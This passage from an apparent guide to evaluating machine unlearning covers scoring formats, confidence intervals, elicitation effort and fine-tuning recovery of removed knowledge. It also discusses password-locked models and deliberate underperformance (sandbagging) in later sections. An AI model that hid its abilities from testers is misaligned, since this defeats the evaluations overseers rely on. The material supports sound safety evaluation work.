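With text scoring, the original model scores 4 points higher than the model that never saw the texts, with a 95% margin of error of about 6 points. This format may not detect knowledge of beekeeping, so the unlearned model's 26% does not show whether it has forgotten anything.

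Even before accounting for sampling error, the chat result is compatible with the unlearned model retaining anywhere from none to almost half of the knowledge. The lower figure comes from its actual chat score. The upper figure assumes that it knew the answers to all the questions it refused or garbled. It would then have scored 34%, and the retained share would be (34 − 6)/(66 − 6), or 47%.

The other two formats are more useful. In raw completion, the retained share is (7 − 5)/(58 − 5), or about 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 10%. In letter scoring, it is (36 − 34)/(76 − 34), or about 5%, with an interval from −11% to 20%. The letter interval is wider mainly because guessing adds noise and narrows the gap between the comparison models. The unlearned model scores 33% when shown the options without the question, so cues in the options could explain most of the difference between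 its 36% letter score and the 25% expected from guessing. On harmless questions about butterflies, it scores within two points of the original model in both formats, so unlearning has probably not damaged its ability to use either format.

The tester could word the conclusion like this:

> On 400 beekeeping questions, the unlearned model retained an estimated 4% of the targeted knowledge when tested by raw completion (95% confidence interval −2% to 10%) and 5% when tested by letter scoring (−11% to 20%). The chat test was inconclusive because of refusals and unreadable answers. Text scoring did not reliably detect the knowledge even in the original model. No test included hints, repeated sampling or further training.

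Two of the four formats were uninformative, so the results don't show that the model failed in every format tested. A headline saying the model has forgotten beekeeping would hide the possibility that a tenth of the knowledge is still available in one format and a fifth in another.

The intervals treat the three scores as independent, but the models answered the same questions, so a paired calculation would usually give narrower intervals. The intervals also treat the 400 questions as a random sample of beekeeping questions, which they are not if the tester chose questions that were easy to grade. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a 2026 publication on statistics for AI tests, warns that common methods of analysis may rely on unstated assumptions and confuse different notions of performance.

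A full report would also include the exact prompts, the model version, the sampling settings and whether thinking was on. Existing checklists for this include *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which has 28 criteria in six categories for reporting chemical and biological tests, and Gringras and Salahshoor's 13-item list for research papers.

### Counting a success in any format

An average can hide a few facts that the model still knows perfectly. One of them may be dangerous even if the retained share is only 4%, so the tester also has to check each fact separately. One real success in any format is enough to refute a claim that the model lacks a fact, but a pass may also be a lucky guess, and each additional format gives a guessing model another chance to pass.

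Take the rule that a model recognises a fact if it picks the right one of four options in at least three of four orders. A pure guesser passes with probability

4 × (1/4)³ × (3/4) + (1/4)⁴ = 13/256, or about 5%

With three independent tests of this kind, the chance of passing at least one is

1 − (1 − 13/256)³, or about 14.5%

On 400 facts, a model that knows none of them would seem to know about 58.

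Requiring the right answer in all four orders lowers a guesser's chance of passing to 0.4% for one test and 1.2% for at least one of three, but it also misses more real knowledge. A model that picks the right option 90% of the time passes the three-of-four rule 95% of the time, but the stricter rule only 66% of the time. Repeating each successful test with new orders works better. About three of the 58 false successes would pass again, while the model that is right 90% of the time would still pass both rounds in 90% of cases.

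These calculations assume random guesses. A model that always picks the longest option will pick the same one in every order, so reordering the options and retesting will not reveal that it is guessing. The tester can detect this by applying the same any-format rule to the model that never saw the material. If that model passes on 70 facts and the tested model passes on 75, the tested model has shown very little knowledge.

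### Reading disagreements between formats

When the formats disagree, the pattern often suggests what to check next.

| Pattern | Possible explanations | Next check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picks the answer from a list but cannot produce it | Recognition without recall, or a shortcut in the options | Show the options alone, then try a first-letter hint |
| Completes the sentence but gives no right answer in chat | Training that suppresses the answer, or difficulty with the chat format | Count refusals and false answers separately, and ask harmless questions in chat |
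| Writes the answer but fails letter scoring | Difficulty linking letters to options | Use letters on harmless questions |
| Passes letter scoring but fails text scoring | Shortcuts, awkward wording, or questions that need their options | Paraphrase the options and check the positive control |
| Fails every question, but a probe finds the answer | Knowledge the model does not use, or a cue the probe learned | Train the same probe on the model that never saw the material |
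| Fails on the subject and on harmless questions too | A damaged model or a faulty test | Repair the format before drawing any conclusion |

If the controls rule out guessing and shortcuts, a success in one format outweighs failures in the others.

### How much effort is enough?

A tester who claims that a model stays ignorant under a stated budget has to do more than run a fixed set of questions. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have. The protocol calls for a baseline, a pilot study and steps to keep test material out of the tuning data. Researchers at the institute report both successful attempts and failed ones, and the failed ones are the main evidence for a claim that knowledge is absent.

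Goemans and colleagues say that how much elicitation testers should do depends on the attacker. For an attacker with little skill, limited elicitation may be enough. For a well-equipped attacker, they want testers to combine better prompts, tools and fine-tuning until no spurious failures remain and further work brings little gain. They also note that the argument that a model lacks a capability could fail if an attacker has better training data than the tester.

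One way to judge the testing effort is to compare the testers with the people they stand in for. *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, an Alignment Forum essay, gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber and outperform the lone attackers a developer worries about. They would not outperform everyone who works on open models, so the essay recommends repeating the tests as methods improve. Retesting protects the public only if the developer still controls the weights and can withdraw the model.

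The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on practice among AI developers, suggests leaving a margin in case better techniques are found, or treating results as valid only for a limited time. This is sensible because, as *The Elicitation Game* notes, people have sometimes brought out hidden abilities long after a model's release.

At the end, METR has the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to prove them wrong. METR described its guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation with them, so testers who follow them may still miss something.

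### Can a finite test support a claim of absence?

No finite number of tests can prove that a model lacks some knowledge. But failed attempts lower the probability that the model has it, and the tester can estimate by how much.

Let π be the probability, before the test, that the model still has the knowledge, and d the probability that the procedure finds it if it is there. If the procedure never raises a false alarm, then after a test that finds nothing

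P(knowledge remains) = π(1 − d)/(π(1 − d) + 1 − π)

Suppose the probability π that the model has the knowledge is 50% before testing. If a procedure that detects hidden knowledge 90% of the time finds nothing, that probability falls to 9%, compared with 41% for a procedure that detects it 30% of the time.

The probability assigned before testing that the model has the knowledge, π, matters as much as the test. Researchers have often found that knowledge survives unlearning, so π might be 90% for an unlearned model, and failing even the better procedure would lower that probability only to 47%. For a carefully filtered model, π might be 10%, and the same result would lower it to about 1%. Identical scores can therefore justify more confidence that the knowledge is absent from a filtered model than from an unlearned one.

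Testers can estimate d by running their procedure on models that they know have a hidden ability. METR suggests using a password-locked model, which another team has trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. If the testers cannot bring out its ability without the password, their failure to find an ability in the model being evaluated is only weak evidence that the ability is absent.

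*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) reports that prompting brought out the hidden abilities of password-locked and circuit-broken models on multiple-choice questions. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked for the circuit-broken model. A value of d measured on multiple choice may therefore be far too high for written answers.

The estimate may also be too high for real cases. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that it may be easier to elicit hidden knowledge from password-locked models than from models that underperform deliberately. Testing several kinds of hidden knowledge would make the estimate more reliable, but not certain.

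Conclusions about which methods work can also change. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) revisits an earlier finding that activation steering, which alters a model's internal states as it runs, fails to bring out hidden abilities. The paper used a different way of choosing what to alter, and steering then matched fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models in multiple-choice tests. A tester who dropped steering because of the earlier finding would have missed a method that works.

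To leave a margin of safety for the remaining uncertainty, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing easier versions of a task to see how far the model is from doing the dangerous one. For factual knowledge, a tester could ask about the textbook facts that a hazardous detail depends on. A model that fails those questions is further from being dangerous than one that misses only the last detail. However, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that inability arguments will become less important as models cross more capability thresholds, because developers will then have to argue that safeguards prevent harm.

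### Could the test teach the answer?

Stronger elicitation creates the opposite problem, information injection, in which the elicitation gives the model the information being tested. This is especially hard to avoid with facts. Clymer and colleagues call supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of correct performance, the gold standard for inability arguments, but a correct answer to a factual question contains the fact. The tester therefore has to train the model on some facts and test it on others. Even then, patterns shared by the two sets can raise the score, as they did on TOFU.

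Giving the same training to the model that never saw the material helps separate what the training teaches from what the unlearned model had kept. Suppose the tester trains all three beekeeping models on 200 of the questions and tests them on the other 200 with letter scoring. The model that never saw the texts goes from 34% to 39%, the original from 76% to 79%, and the unlearned model from 36% to 57%. The first model's 5-point gain is a rough measure of how much the training teaches. The retained share is now (57 − 39)/(79 − 39), or 45%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 25% to 65%. The unlearned model had kept much of the knowledge, although raw completion and letter scoring had shown almost none of it before the training.

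Feng and colleagues describe an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which a model trained with RMU scored 29.9% on the WMDP biology questions. After further training on five samples from the retain set, the material the model was supposed to keep, it scored 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. Five such samples could hardly have taught it about 400 answers, and always picking the longest option would not score that high.

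When further training recovers nothing, the tester should also consider whether the training data was in the wrong format. Feng and colleagues unlearned the same biology in two models, using multiple-choice questions for one and whole documents for the other, then retrained each on both kinds of data. Recovery tended to take fewer samples when the retraining format matched the unlearning format. A tester who doesn't know which format the developer used for unlearning should try several.

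Feng and colleagues also recommend that testers disclose an "injection budget", a limit on how much information their prompts or training data could add. There is no agreed way to measure that amount.

An attacker ends up with a capable model whether training revived the knowledge or taught it, so the distinction may not matter for a release decision. The decision depends on how much easier the released model makes this, which developers can test by comparing it with a model that never saw the material. If that model reaches the same score after the same training, the released model gives the attacker no advantage. If that model needs far more data, the attacker is benefiting from knowledge that the developer failed to remove.
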